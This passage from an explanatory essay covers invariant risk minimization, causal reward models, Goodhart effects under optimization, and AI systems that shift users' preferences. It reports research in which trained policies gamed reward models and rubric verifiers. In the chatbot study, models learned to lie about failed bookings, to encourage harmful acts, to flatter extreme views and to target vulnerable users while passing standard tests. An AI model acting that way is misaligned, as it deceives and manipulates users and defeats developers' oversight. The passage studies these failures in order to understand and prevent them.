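However, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that IRM often fails when there are too many spurious features. In their model, some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the spurious ones have a relation that varies. In the linear case, IRM finds the right predictor only when there are more training environments than spurious features. Otherwise, some combination of the spurious features will look stable across all the training environments.

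For example, suppose two spurious features have random noise of variance 1. For items with a positive label, they average 3 and 1 in one environment, and 1 and 3 in another. (For a negative label, the signs are reversed.) Their sum averages 4 in both environments, so a classifier based on the sum is equally good in both and meets IRM's requirement. The classifier is also right 99.8 percent of the time, so IRM may select it over one based on a genuine cause. If the averages in a third environment are −1 and −3, the same classifier will be wrong 99.8 percent of the time there. Each additional environment rules out some of these coincidences, but images can have thousands of spurious features, and datasets rarely have that many environments.

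The result for nonlinear models is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only the stable features on inputs close to the training environments and all the features elsewhere. It satisfies the penalized form of IRM almost perfectly, because the training data hardly ever contain an input on which it uses the other features. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like an ordinary model trained without any attempt to avoid spurious features. If the spurious correlations there are reversed strongly enough, it is almost always wrong. The proof shows that such a predictor exists and scores well on IRM's objective, not that training will produce it. Still, a good IRM score does not guarantee that a model will avoid spurious features outside the conditions seen in training, and applicants who respond to a new rule may well create conditions that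 the old data did not cover.

Later work has clarified when IRM can succeed, but has not removed these limits. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) showed that there can be several invariant predictors, and that the one that does best in training can do badly in other environments. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an alternative that concentrates on the environments with the highest errors. Under stated conditions, this method converges to the best predictor among those with equal error in all environments, but that predictor is guaranteed to be the causal one only under further conditions.

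Researchers still use IRM and its variants. *RMBRec* (2026), which applies them to product recommendation, found more stable results with a variant that penalizes differences in error between environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues had already shown that their negative results extend to that variant. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) presents IRM as a way to keep only the correlations that hold across environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), on text classification, states more plainly that this requires the spurious correlations to vary across the training environments. IRM is therefore useful to someone who has varied data and knows roughly which shifts to expect, but it cannot establish that a feature is a cause.

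People's responses to a rule can provide the missing variation. In *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021) imagine a university whose records show that successful students tended to have good school grades and parents who drove expensive cars to the visit day. If the university rewards expensive cars, families will rent them, the link between cars and success will weaken, and the next version of the formula will give cars less weight. If it rewards grades, students will study more and do better at university, so grades will keep their weight. Bechavod and colleagues proved that, in a simple linear model, regular retraining eventually finds the true effect of every feature.

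Their proof requires the changes to be real investments. Students who cheat on an exam raise their grades without learning more, so their responses would not help the university discover that knowledge matters. The search can also be slow. Yan and colleagues give procedures for finding the causal structure among n features by announcing a series of scoring rules and observing how people respond. One takes n rounds, and another, which allows a wider range of costs, takes up to n(n − 1)/2. With 20 features, the second could take 190 rounds, and a bank may wait a year or more in each round to see who repays. The procedures also assume that no hidden factor affects two of the variables at once, so they do not apply to the lending example, where people's background is unobserved.

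## Reward models built to respond only to the causes of quality

A company that trains a language model can test causes much faster than a bank can, because it can change one thing about an answer and ask which version is better. Researchers have used such edits to build reward models that should respond only to what makes an answer good. A reward model learns from human judgments to score an AI system's outputs. Developers use the score to choose among answers, or to train the system that writes them, which researchers call the policy. The policy is the optimizer, and the score is a proxy for quality.

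### How length and flattery get into the score

The training data are usually pairs of answers to the same question, with a label for the one people preferred. In the standard method, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, the reward model gives each answer A a score s(A), and

P(people prefer A₁ to A₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A₁) − s(A₂)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of 1 point gives 73 percent and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

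This procedure ignores the reasons for people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of informative answers, which tend to be both better and longer. A reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality, and selecting answers by its score then produces longer answers that are no better. Formatting can affect the score in the same way. Flattery can also affect it more directly, if the people who label the answers like being flattered. Flattery is then a cause of the labels but not of quality, so a method that looks for the causes of the labels would keep it in the score.

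*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the length effect by rewriting answers to change their length but not their content. An ordinary reward model gave the shorter version the higher score only 24.6 percent of the time. The direction of the effect depends on the data. On mathematical problems, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary reward models scored longer answers lower.

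### Better answers, worse answers and ties

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, June 2025) introduced Crome, a method developed mainly at Google DeepMind. Its causal graph divides an answer's attributes into two groups. Causal attributes, such as accuracy and relevance, determine the true reward together with the question. All other attributes, such as length and formatting, are spurious. Crome does not require a list of the spurious attributes, which may be very numerous.

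Crome first prompts a large language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, to identify which attributes matter for each question. The same model then rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one attribute at a time. For a question about the causes of global warming, it might improve a poor answer's accuracy by adding an explanation of how greenhouse gases trap heat. The reward model learns to score the better version higher.

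A second set of pairs should teach it to ignore everything else. Crome takes two answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. For instance, two summaries of a Renaissance comedy become answers to a programmer's question about cable standards. Both are now useless, so the pair gets a tie label, even if one is longer or better organized. If Δ is the difference between their scores and σ is the function that turns a difference into a probability, the penalty for a tied pair is

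−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points. A reward model could in principle minimize it by ignoring length in irrelevant answers while still rewarding length in relevant ones, so it is important to test the effect of length on relevant answers too.

The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each reward model picked the better answer. RewardBench is a standard collection of such pairs, and the last column covers those whose better answer is at least 100 tokens (word fragments) shorter. *RRM* (2024) describes an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs, using answers to other questions.

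| | RewardBench average | Safety | Reasoning | Better answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 81.2 | 77.5 | 85.9 | 63.5 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 74.7 | 87.3 | 67.7 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 87.1 | 94.4 | 83.2 |

The 2025 version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* reported gains over RRM of up to 5.4 points on average, 13.2 in safety and 7.2 in reasoning. Those figures match a single training run. The 2026 conference version reports the averages over three runs, which are 5.3, 12.4 and 7.1. These results are for models that compare two answers directly. When the reward model had to score each answer separately, the average gain was only 2.0 points, and accuracy on difficult chat questions fell by 3.3.

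The length result is good evidence that the tie labels did more than teach the model about irrelevant answers. Crome also did better than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of edit that should leave the ranking of two answers unchanged, such as paraphrases and odd punctuation. But its accuracy was 31 points lower than RRM's on one of the other two, which appends code to the answers. Nobody designed that edit to exploit Crome, and training would reward a policy for finding others like it.

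Srivastava and colleagues also trained policies against the reward models. Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model, wrote answers, each reward model labeled the better ones, and direct preference optimization trained Gemma to make those more likely. A judge model then compared each policy's answers with a reference model's. The Crome policy won 78.5 percent of the comparisons, slightly fewer than the RRM policy's 79.6 percent, but after a correction for length it led 59.9 to 56.2 percent. Its answers were only 4 percent shorter than those of the policy trained with the ordinary reward model. Greater length may have come with more useful content, but a reward model that handles length well in fixed pairs of answers does not necessarily produce a policy that writes briefly.

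### Separating the causes inside the model

CausalRM, a method by Yang and colleagues, needs no rewrites. A language model turns a question and answer into a long list of numbers, and CausalRM divides the information in that list into two parts. Only the first part can affect the score. A second scorer predicts people's preferences from the second part, and training adjusts the division to make those predictions fail. Another component must rebuild the original list from both parts, so the model cannot discard information.

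This objective does not distinguish a cause from a reliable correlate. If labelers usually chose longer answers, length would help to predict their choices, and the objective would favor putting it in the first part. Invariant prediction has the same difficulty with data from a single environment. Even so, CausalRM did well when Yang and colleagues planted a spurious feature by adding a stock opening phrase to 80 percent of the preferred training answers and 20 percent of the rejected ones. On test answers where the phrase no longer indicated which was better, CausalRM's accuracy was 1.7 points lower than after normal training, while an ordinary reward model's was 11.4 points lower. A penalty on how much information the first part can hold may explain some of CausalRM's advantage, since InfoRM, an earlier method with a similar penalty, lost 4.0 points.

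Yang and colleagues then trained policies by reinforcement learning, in which the policy repeatedly writes answers and shifts toward those with higher scores. In mathematics, checking the final answers measures the goal directly. The table shows averages for two sets of math problems similar to those used in training.

| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs (%) | Policy's correct answers after training (%) |
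|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 66.9 |
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 67.8 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 | 48.0 |
| GoalRM (another earlier method) | 68.3 | 72.5 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 74.0 |

InfoRM was less than 2 points worse than the ordinary reward model at ranking pairs, but the policy trained on it lost almost 19 points of accuracy while its predicted reward stayed high. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a policy optimizes the score. But with CausalRM, predicted reward and correct answers moved together throughout training. In open-ended dialogue, a judge model compared answers from the CausalRM policy and the ordinary reward model's policy. It preferred the CausalRM policy's answers in 54.8 percent of comparisons and the other policy's in 12.1 percent, and the rest were ties.

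CARP, the method of Lu and colleagues, instead measures quality by how well the question can be worked out from the answer, since an answer that addresses the question should reveal it. They trained a decoder to do this and used its error to adjust how strongly each preference pair influences the reward model. This raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2 to 86.8 percent, compared with 85.9 for RRM. In the length test, the shorter rewrite now got the higher score 48.0 percent of the time, which is close to indifference.

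Lu and colleagues used CARP only to pick the best of 8 answers, where the length-corrected win rate rose from 48.3 to 49.9 percent. They did not train a policy against it. Answers that stay on topic are better for most questions, but worse for some of the most important ones. They note that their signal works against safety, because a refusal to help with a harmful request looks off-topic. CARP's safety accuracy was 88.2 percent, compared with 89.7 percent for the ordinary reward model.

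### Whether a policy is just another source of answers

Crome's causal graph comes with an explicit claim of invariance. Srivastava and colleagues assume that the relation between causal attributes and reward would stay the same if somebody repeated the process of writing and labeling answers, perhaps with a different labeler or answer generator, although correlations with spurious attributes might change. The interventions covered by the claim are therefore changes of labeler or answer generator.

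The part of the assumption about labelers is doubtful even without an optimizer. One labeler may want a thorough answer and another a brief one, so they can rightly reward the same attributes differently. The assumption works best for attributes that almost everybody values in the same way, such as correct arithmetic.

A policy in training is another answer generator. If the causal attributes are complete, the assumption about the true reward covers it, since an accurate and relevant answer is equally good whoever wrote it. But training raises the learned score, and the assumption doesn't guarantee that this score will keep tracking the true reward. Unlike a switch between ordinary generators, which changes the spurious attributes without regard to the reward model's mistakes, training a policy on the score shifts them in whichever direction the model mistakenly scores higher.

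The policy can also imitate the causal attributes themselves. A reward model's only input is text, so it has to estimate accuracy from signs such as a precise figure or a confident citation. An invented citation can raise that estimate, just as a forged payslip raises apparent income. Separating causal attributes from spurious ones does not prevent this, because the policy writes the text from which the causal attributes are estimated.

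Srivastava and colleagues proved that, in an idealized version of Crome, the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes. The proof assumes perfect rewrites and spurious attributes that are not effects of causal ones. Their illustration does not fit the second assumption, since making an answer clearer can change its length. They wrote that Crome's ability to handle entirely new kinds of spurious correlation "remains an empirical question." The evidence on that question depends on how strongly anyone has optimized against the reward score.

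### How hard best-of-N selection pushes

Most tests of Crome under optimization pressure use best-of-N selection, in which a policy writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Crome kept its advantage over RRM as N grew, winning about twice as often as it lost at both N = 4 and N = 32. With N = 4, a judge model preferred Crome's pick in 28.0 percent of cases and RRM's in 14.1 percent. With N = 32, the figures were 45.5 and 22.0 percent. The remaining cases were ties.

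Researchers measure this pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is roughly how far selection moves the distribution of answers away from the original policy. Rank all the answers the policy might write by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Best-of-N selection makes an answer at rank u more or less likely by a factor of N × u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected answers gives

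KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

This is exact if no two answers have the same score, and an upper bound otherwise. With natural logarithms, it gives 1.2 nats for N = 8, 1.8 for N = 16 and 2.5 for N = 32.

Reinforcement learning can go much further than selection. In summarization experiments that OpenAI published in 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues trained policies to distances of up to roughly 250 nats, while even 10 nats of selection would take about 60,000 candidates per question. People preferred the summaries after light training, but with heavy training higher scores eventually went with worse summaries. The distances for the two methods are not strictly comparable, because reinforcement learning also makes changes that don't affect the score, so a nat of training may raise the score less than a nat of selection.

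The more important difference is that best-of-16 selection can make an answer at most 16 times as likely as before, while reinforcement learning has no such cap. If the original policy uses some trick in one answer in a million, the trick will appear in at most 16 selected answers in a million. Reinforcement learning can train a policy to use it every time, with a KL divergence from the original policy of about 14 nats, the natural logarithm of a million.

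Even mild selection did some harm in Crome's tests. Srivastava and colleagues gave Gemma 2 harmful requests and counted how often the selected answer complied.

| N | Ordinary reward model (%) | RRM (%) | Crome (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8 | 32.5 | 32.2 |
| 8 | 38.5 | 38.2 | 36.4 |
| 32 | 42.1 | 41.7 | 39.4 |

Crome's lead grew with N, as Srivastava and colleagues emphasize, but compliance with harmful requests also rose with N for every reward model, including Crome. Refusals of harmless requests fell slightly over the same range, so part of the change may be a general shift toward answering. In this test, training on causal attributes slowed the damage from optimization but did not stop it.

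### Why rare errors can decide the outcome

Suppose the quality of a policy's answers follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model measures quality perfectly, except that one answer in 1,000, regardless of quality, contains something that adds 10 points to its score. Across all the policy's answers, score and quality have a correlation of 0.95. The next table gives the average quality of the selected answer.

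| N | KL (nats) | Perfect reward model | Reward model with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.77 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.51 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.24 | 1.37 |

The flaw is almost invisible at N = 16, but at N = 1,000 some candidate usually triggers it and wins regardless of its quality. A developer who tested the reward model only up to N = 32 would have good reason to trust it, but would get worse answers at N = 1,000 than at N = 16.

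El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out the general case in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is an error independent of it, and ask what happens to G as selection keeps a smaller and smaller top fraction of M. The effect on G depends on the tail of the error, or how quickly very large errors become rare. They become rare extremely fast in a normal distribution but remain much more common in a power law, where the density falls like 1/x^β.

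| Goal | Error | Effect of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps rising |
| Bounded | Exponential | The goal rises, then levels off |
| Bounded | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to its average without selection |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail than the goal's | The measure remains an excellent guide |

When M is very high, either G or ξ must be unusually high. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality, nearly all the top scores come from errors.

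El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit for cases with thick tails. Selecting a top fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal, may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9 the limit is about the top half, and with 0.99 it is the top 14 percent. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is cautious, since in the example above it would stop at the top third, although quality keeps improving well past that point. But it shows why a correlation that looks excellent in ordinary data offers little protection under strong selection.

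The error may also depend on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) studied two such cases in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. In the first, goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more. Selection then still raises the goal without limit, whatever the correlation between them. In the second, the error has a power-law tail and tends to be largest where the goal is lowest. Selection then drives the goal down to its minimum, and the goal falls faster when the tail is thinner, because an extreme error is then likely only when the goal is extremely low. This kind of error is plausible for language models, since a policy that invents its whole answer is free to include every sign of quality.

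In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi find that a model makes the proxy and the goal diverge when it learns from data with a causal structure without taking that structure into account. They distinguish three such structures, including the familiar hidden common cause. This is a good reason to build causal reward models. But removing the influence of a common cause can greatly reduce the typical error without making the remaining large errors rare, and the large errors are the ones that matter under strong optimization. RewardBench accuracy measures how often a reward model ranks ordinary pairs correctly, so it provides little evidence about large errors.

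*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes that nobody can predict the point where further optimization becomes harmful, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a fixed limit on optimization. The first claim is reasonable when nobody knows the tail of the error distribution. The second needs more support, because a developer who cannot predict the turning point may still notice it during training. The conference talk *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* suggests what to watch for, arguing that the useful test is whether further improvements in the proxy still bring matching improvements in the target, rather than whether the two are correlated.

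### Policies that learned to satisfy the checklist

Experiments on rubrics have tracked both quantities during training. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, such as "mentions the risk of bleeding", for judging answers to a particular question. A language model called the verifier checks which criteria an answer meets, and the weighted total is the reward. Crome's lists of causal attributes are also rubrics, but they only guide the rewriting of training data, whereas a policy trained on rubric rewards optimizes the list directly.

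In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. One set of runs used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies checked the verifiers' verdicts but were not used in training. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the verifier newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share that all three checkers rejected.

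With the weak verifier, that share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. The reward kept climbing while the checkers' scores leveled off. On a separate medical test, the policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger verifier, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend. The policy was still improving on the medical test at the end.

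The verifier mistakenly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right topic. The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training or between verifiers, although the weak verifier made about seven times as many. The policy seems to have exploited the same few errors more often, without needing elaborate deception. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had warned that its results might not hold for models able to manipulate the proxy deliberately, which its 2022 models could not do.

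Even when the policy was trained with a better verifier, strong judge models preferred its answers to the original model's only when they used the rubric. When they judged overall quality without it, they preferred the original model's answers. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubrics mostly rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Each criterion may have described a real cause of quality, but meeting the criteria predicted overall quality only while the policy maintained the qualities the rubrics omitted. Haavelmo's distinction between potential and factual influence fits this case, because an omitted quality can seem unimportant until optimization changes it.

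Other work from 2026 treats gaming as a gradual shift of effort. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the verifier's score as the sum of true reward, bias, and noise, and treats hacking as the stage where the bias grows but the true reward does not. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a constant bias cannot explain why a verifier's score rises while a stronger judge's score falls, so this divergence is evidence that the policy has adapted. It randomly omits part of the rubric at every step, which makes it harder for the policy to tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty rubrics before training.

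Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside checkers. They compared the probabilities the policy assigned to answers with and without access to the rubric. The gap narrowed as the checkers' scores rose, with a correlation of at least 0.91 in every run, and was smallest within 100 steps of the checkers' peak. A developer could have used this to decide roughly when to stop training with the weak verifier. With the strong verifier, the gap was still narrowing at the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model. The signal compares the policy with the rubric, so it cannot detect a quality that the rubric omits.

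## Systems that change the preferences they are meant to serve

Loan rules, causal reward models and rubrics all assume that what people want stays the same while somebody optimizes for it. Haavelmo doubted this even for a demand schedule, which lists how much of a product a person would buy at each price. The schedule may describe what the buyer does whenever the price has a given value, regardless of what happened before, or only how they would respond to the next price change from their present position. After living with the new price, they may feel differently than they expected to and follow a different schedule. In that case, past purchases come from many schedules, and a curve drawn through them does not show how the buyer will respond to the next change.

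Suppose a coffee drinker's monthly purchase is

x = 0.5 × (last month's purchase) + 10 − price

At a price of 5, purchases settle at 10. If the price falls to 3 and stays there, they rise to 14. When the price returns to 5, the person buys 12 that month instead of 10. A schedule that relates purchases to price alone no longer holds, but the equation that includes last month's purchase is still exact. Haavelmo suggested that adding the buyer's past positions as variables may turn a shifting relation into a stable one. He expected real cases to need the whole sequence of past positions and the time between them, and thought the only way to find out whether this would work was to try it.

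An equation for how a buyer's habit forms makes the buyer predictable again, which is all a forecaster needs. But a seller who knows the equation can also use it to build up the habit, for instance by charging a low price for a while.

### A recommender that moves taste

Suppose an app shows a user one item per period. Let x be how sensational the item is and θ the level the user likes best. Engagement is

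1 − (x − θ)² + 0.4x

The squared term lowers engagement when the item doesn't match the user's taste. The last term slightly raises engagement with sensational items for every user. Each period, taste moves a tenth of the way toward what the app shows.

Engagement is highest where −2(x − θ) + 0.4 = 0, so the app's best choice is always x = θ + 0.2. The user's taste then rises by 0.02 each period, from 0.2 to 0.8 over 30 periods. Engagement rises from 1.12 to 1.36, but for a user who still had the original taste, engagement with what the app now shows would be only 0.76.

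The engagement equation and the rule for how taste changes are both invariant, holding exactly whatever the recommender does. A developer who tested them at the start and again at the end would find nothing wrong, even though the taste that the objective was meant to serve had changed.

This recommender looks only one period ahead. A recommender that plans further ahead gains more from showing sensational items, because each unit of x raises taste by 0.1 and so adds 0.04 to engagement in every later period. With n periods still to come, its best choice is x = θ + 0.2 + 0.02n. Over 30 periods, it moves taste from 0.2 to 1.67 and gets only 9 percent more engagement than the recommender that looks one period ahead.

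### Predicting and penalizing the shift

A designer could use a response model to find out what a recommender would do to people's tastes before releasing it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a neural network on records of what users had seen and chosen. The network estimates each user's present preferences from their history and predicts their next choice. This is close to Haavelmo's remedy, since past positions are among the inputs. The designer can repeat the prediction step by step to simulate how preferences would develop under a recommender no one has used yet.

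The designer also needs a standard for judging the shifts. Carroll and colleagues chose two reference points they considered fairly safe: the user's initial preferences, and the "natural" preferences the user would develop if the recommendations were random. Their penalized recommender adds up the engagement its choices would earn under each of the user's current, initial and natural preferences, and maximizes the total.

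They tested this on simulated users, because nobody can observe real preferences directly. The simulated users tended to adopt preferences they expected the recommendations to satisfy. Their choices were also more predictable in some regions of preference space, so a recommender optimizing for the long term could benefit from shifting their preferences into those regions. The table shows results for recommenders trained on the simulated users themselves.

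| Recommender | Engagement by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step ahead, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but its choices had no value when judged by users' initial preferences. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues call that reduction slight, but a company might disagree. The rise in the sum is weak evidence that the penalty protects users, because the penalized recommenders were trained to raise that sum.

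The method still worked when the recommender learned only from the neural network's simulations, which is more informative. When tested on the original simulated users, the penalized version had a sum of 15.52 and the unpenalized one 3.36. The network had predicted 7.17 for the unpenalized version, so it ranked the two correctly but scored the more harmful one much too high. The response model in Kenya also ranked rules better than it predicted their errors.

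These results depend on the rule for how preferences change, which Carroll and colleagues took from an economic theory and applied to every user. Real preferences also respond to beliefs about the world, and a model might need far more varied data to capture that. The researchers also deliberately chose a setting in which the recommender has an incentive to shift preferences, so the results don't show how often real recommenders have this incentive.

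### Chatbots trained on their users' ratings

Chatbot developers can create a similar incentive by training on users' own ratings instead of those of paid labelers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with a safety-trained model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and used other language models to simulate users. In each round, the simulated users rated their conversations with the chatbot, and training made the best-rated replies more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely.

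They chose four situations in which honest or careful replies might get poor ratings:

| Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-like chat wants to do something harmful | To encourage it |
| A booking tool fails where the user can't see it | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is undecided about trying something harmful | To leave out the drawbacks |
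| A user asks about politics | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behavior.

Most real users would not reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so in the therapy setting Williams and colleagues reduced the share of users who did. Even when those users made up only 2 percent of the total, the chatbot learned to identify them from what they said about themselves, and to behave properly with everybody else. Treating the two groups differently earns the highest total rating, because each group gets the replies it rates best. It also hides the problem from standard tests for flattery and toxic language, on which this chatbot scored the same as the original model.

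The remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when these examples made up three-quarters of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data usually helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot trained with this filter stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to discourage people from traveling instead, which is harder to detect.

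In most of these settings, the chatbot exploited weaknesses that the users already had. The undecided users come closest to the recommender example, because the chatbot got better ratings by changing what they did next. Users who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. They also tried training over conversations of up to 10 steps, where slower kinds of influence might raise ratings, but training became unstable and harmful behavior did not increase much. The experiments are good evidence that a chatbot trained on ratings learns to target the people whose ratings are easiest to win, but weaker evidence that such training changes what people want.

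### What happens to real people

The best field evidence comes from the social network X, whose default feed ranks posts by how likely users are to engage with them. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to this feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023, which switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others. The News Minute's *A few weeks of X's algorithm can make you more right-wing* reports that, among the 4,965 participants, those who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans favor, such as crime and immigration, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, positively.

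Switching the algorithm off did not reverse these effects. While it was on, people had begun to follow more right-leaning accounts, and they kept following them afterwards. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, gives this as the reason the effects persisted. Two people with the same chronological feed can therefore hold different views because one of them used the algorithm first, as in the second kind of demand schedule Haavelmo describes. This persistence may also explain why earlier experiments on Meta's platforms, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effects.

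The feed changed people's opinions on current issues but not the party they identified with. The experiment did not test whether changing people's views made them more engaged, so the shift may have been a side effect of ranking posts. In other experiments, the choice of posts also affected attitudes. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, posts picked by an engagement algorithm made readers feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents. The News Minute describes a 2025 experiment in which reranking feeds to show less partisan hostility changed feelings toward opponents by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

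Behavior can change lastingly without a change in tastes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment with a temporary campaign on a content platform. Engagement stayed different after the campaign ended, and much of the evidence points to the recommender, which had learned from people's behavior during the campaign and rearranged their feeds. Engagement can also rise on content that people dislike. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* suggests that Democrats on X reply to posts that conflict with their values, and that the algorithm responds to these replies by showing them more such posts. That explanation fits the data, but nobody has yet tested it by experiment.

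Conversations with AI systems can change attitudes more directly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a political issue with a model instructed to persuade them. Conversations with GPT-4o changed their views 41 percent more than an AI-written message did, and conversations with GPT-4.5 changed them 52 percent more. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on behavior as well as attitudes.

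These effects fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), 2,782 people rated their attitudes again 5 to 10 months after a conversation, and about 14 percent of the AI's effect remained. In a separate test with charity donations, neither the AI nor professional fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about 4.5 months later. Researchers in all of these experiments set out to persuade people, so the results show what a conversation can do, but not what a system trained on engagement would do.

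Fading also offers less protection when exposure is repeated. Suppose taste in the recommender example also moves 5 percent of the way back toward 0.2 each period. The short-sighted recommender still adds 0.02 a period, and the two effects balance when taste reaches 0.6. Most of the shift would eventually disappear if the user left the app, but it would persist for as long as they stayed.

### Whose preferences should count

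If a system can change what people want, its designer has to decide which of their preferences it should satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A person's state of mind θ determines a reward function, which gives a value to each thing the system might do, and the system's actions can change θ. If some way of acting is best according to every θ the person could reach, the designer can choose it. Otherwise the case is "normatively ambiguous", and the designer has to decide which reward functions count. They compare eight ways of making that decision.

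| Preferences that count | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Current, at each moment | It can pay to make people easier to satisfy |
| Final | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial | People may be unable to change their minds |
| Those people would have had without the system | The system can't help people improve on them |
| Current, but the system may not influence them | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
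| Current, looking one step ahead | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay |
| Idealized | Somebody has to decide which preferences are the right ones |
| All those the person could have | Often only doing nothing is acceptable to all of them |

Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whose recommender can show him conspiracy theories. He strongly dislikes them at first, so the first showing scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he values each later showing at +100. A system that adds up his satisfaction at the time of each showing breaks even after two and is ahead after three, so it will convert him if it plans at least three showings ahead. They also prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the person's average satisfaction after the change can be higher than any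 the system could achieve without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

Judging by final preferences is worse in this respect. Bob would approve of the first showing in hindsight, so converting him scores well even if the system acts only once. The usual way of training chatbots somewhat resembles this option, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced their judgment.

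Judging a system by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he already believes in them, the system will keep showing them to him, and if he loses interest it will win him back. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because he will say that he wants more. Serving initial preferences can also lead a system to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

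Idealized preferences are those a person would have under better conditions, for instance with more knowledge and fewer errors of reasoning. They would be a good target if somebody could identify them, but identifying them requires judging which changes count as improvements. And if the designer decides that Derek's ambition is the right preference to serve, the system will again push him into a life he hates.

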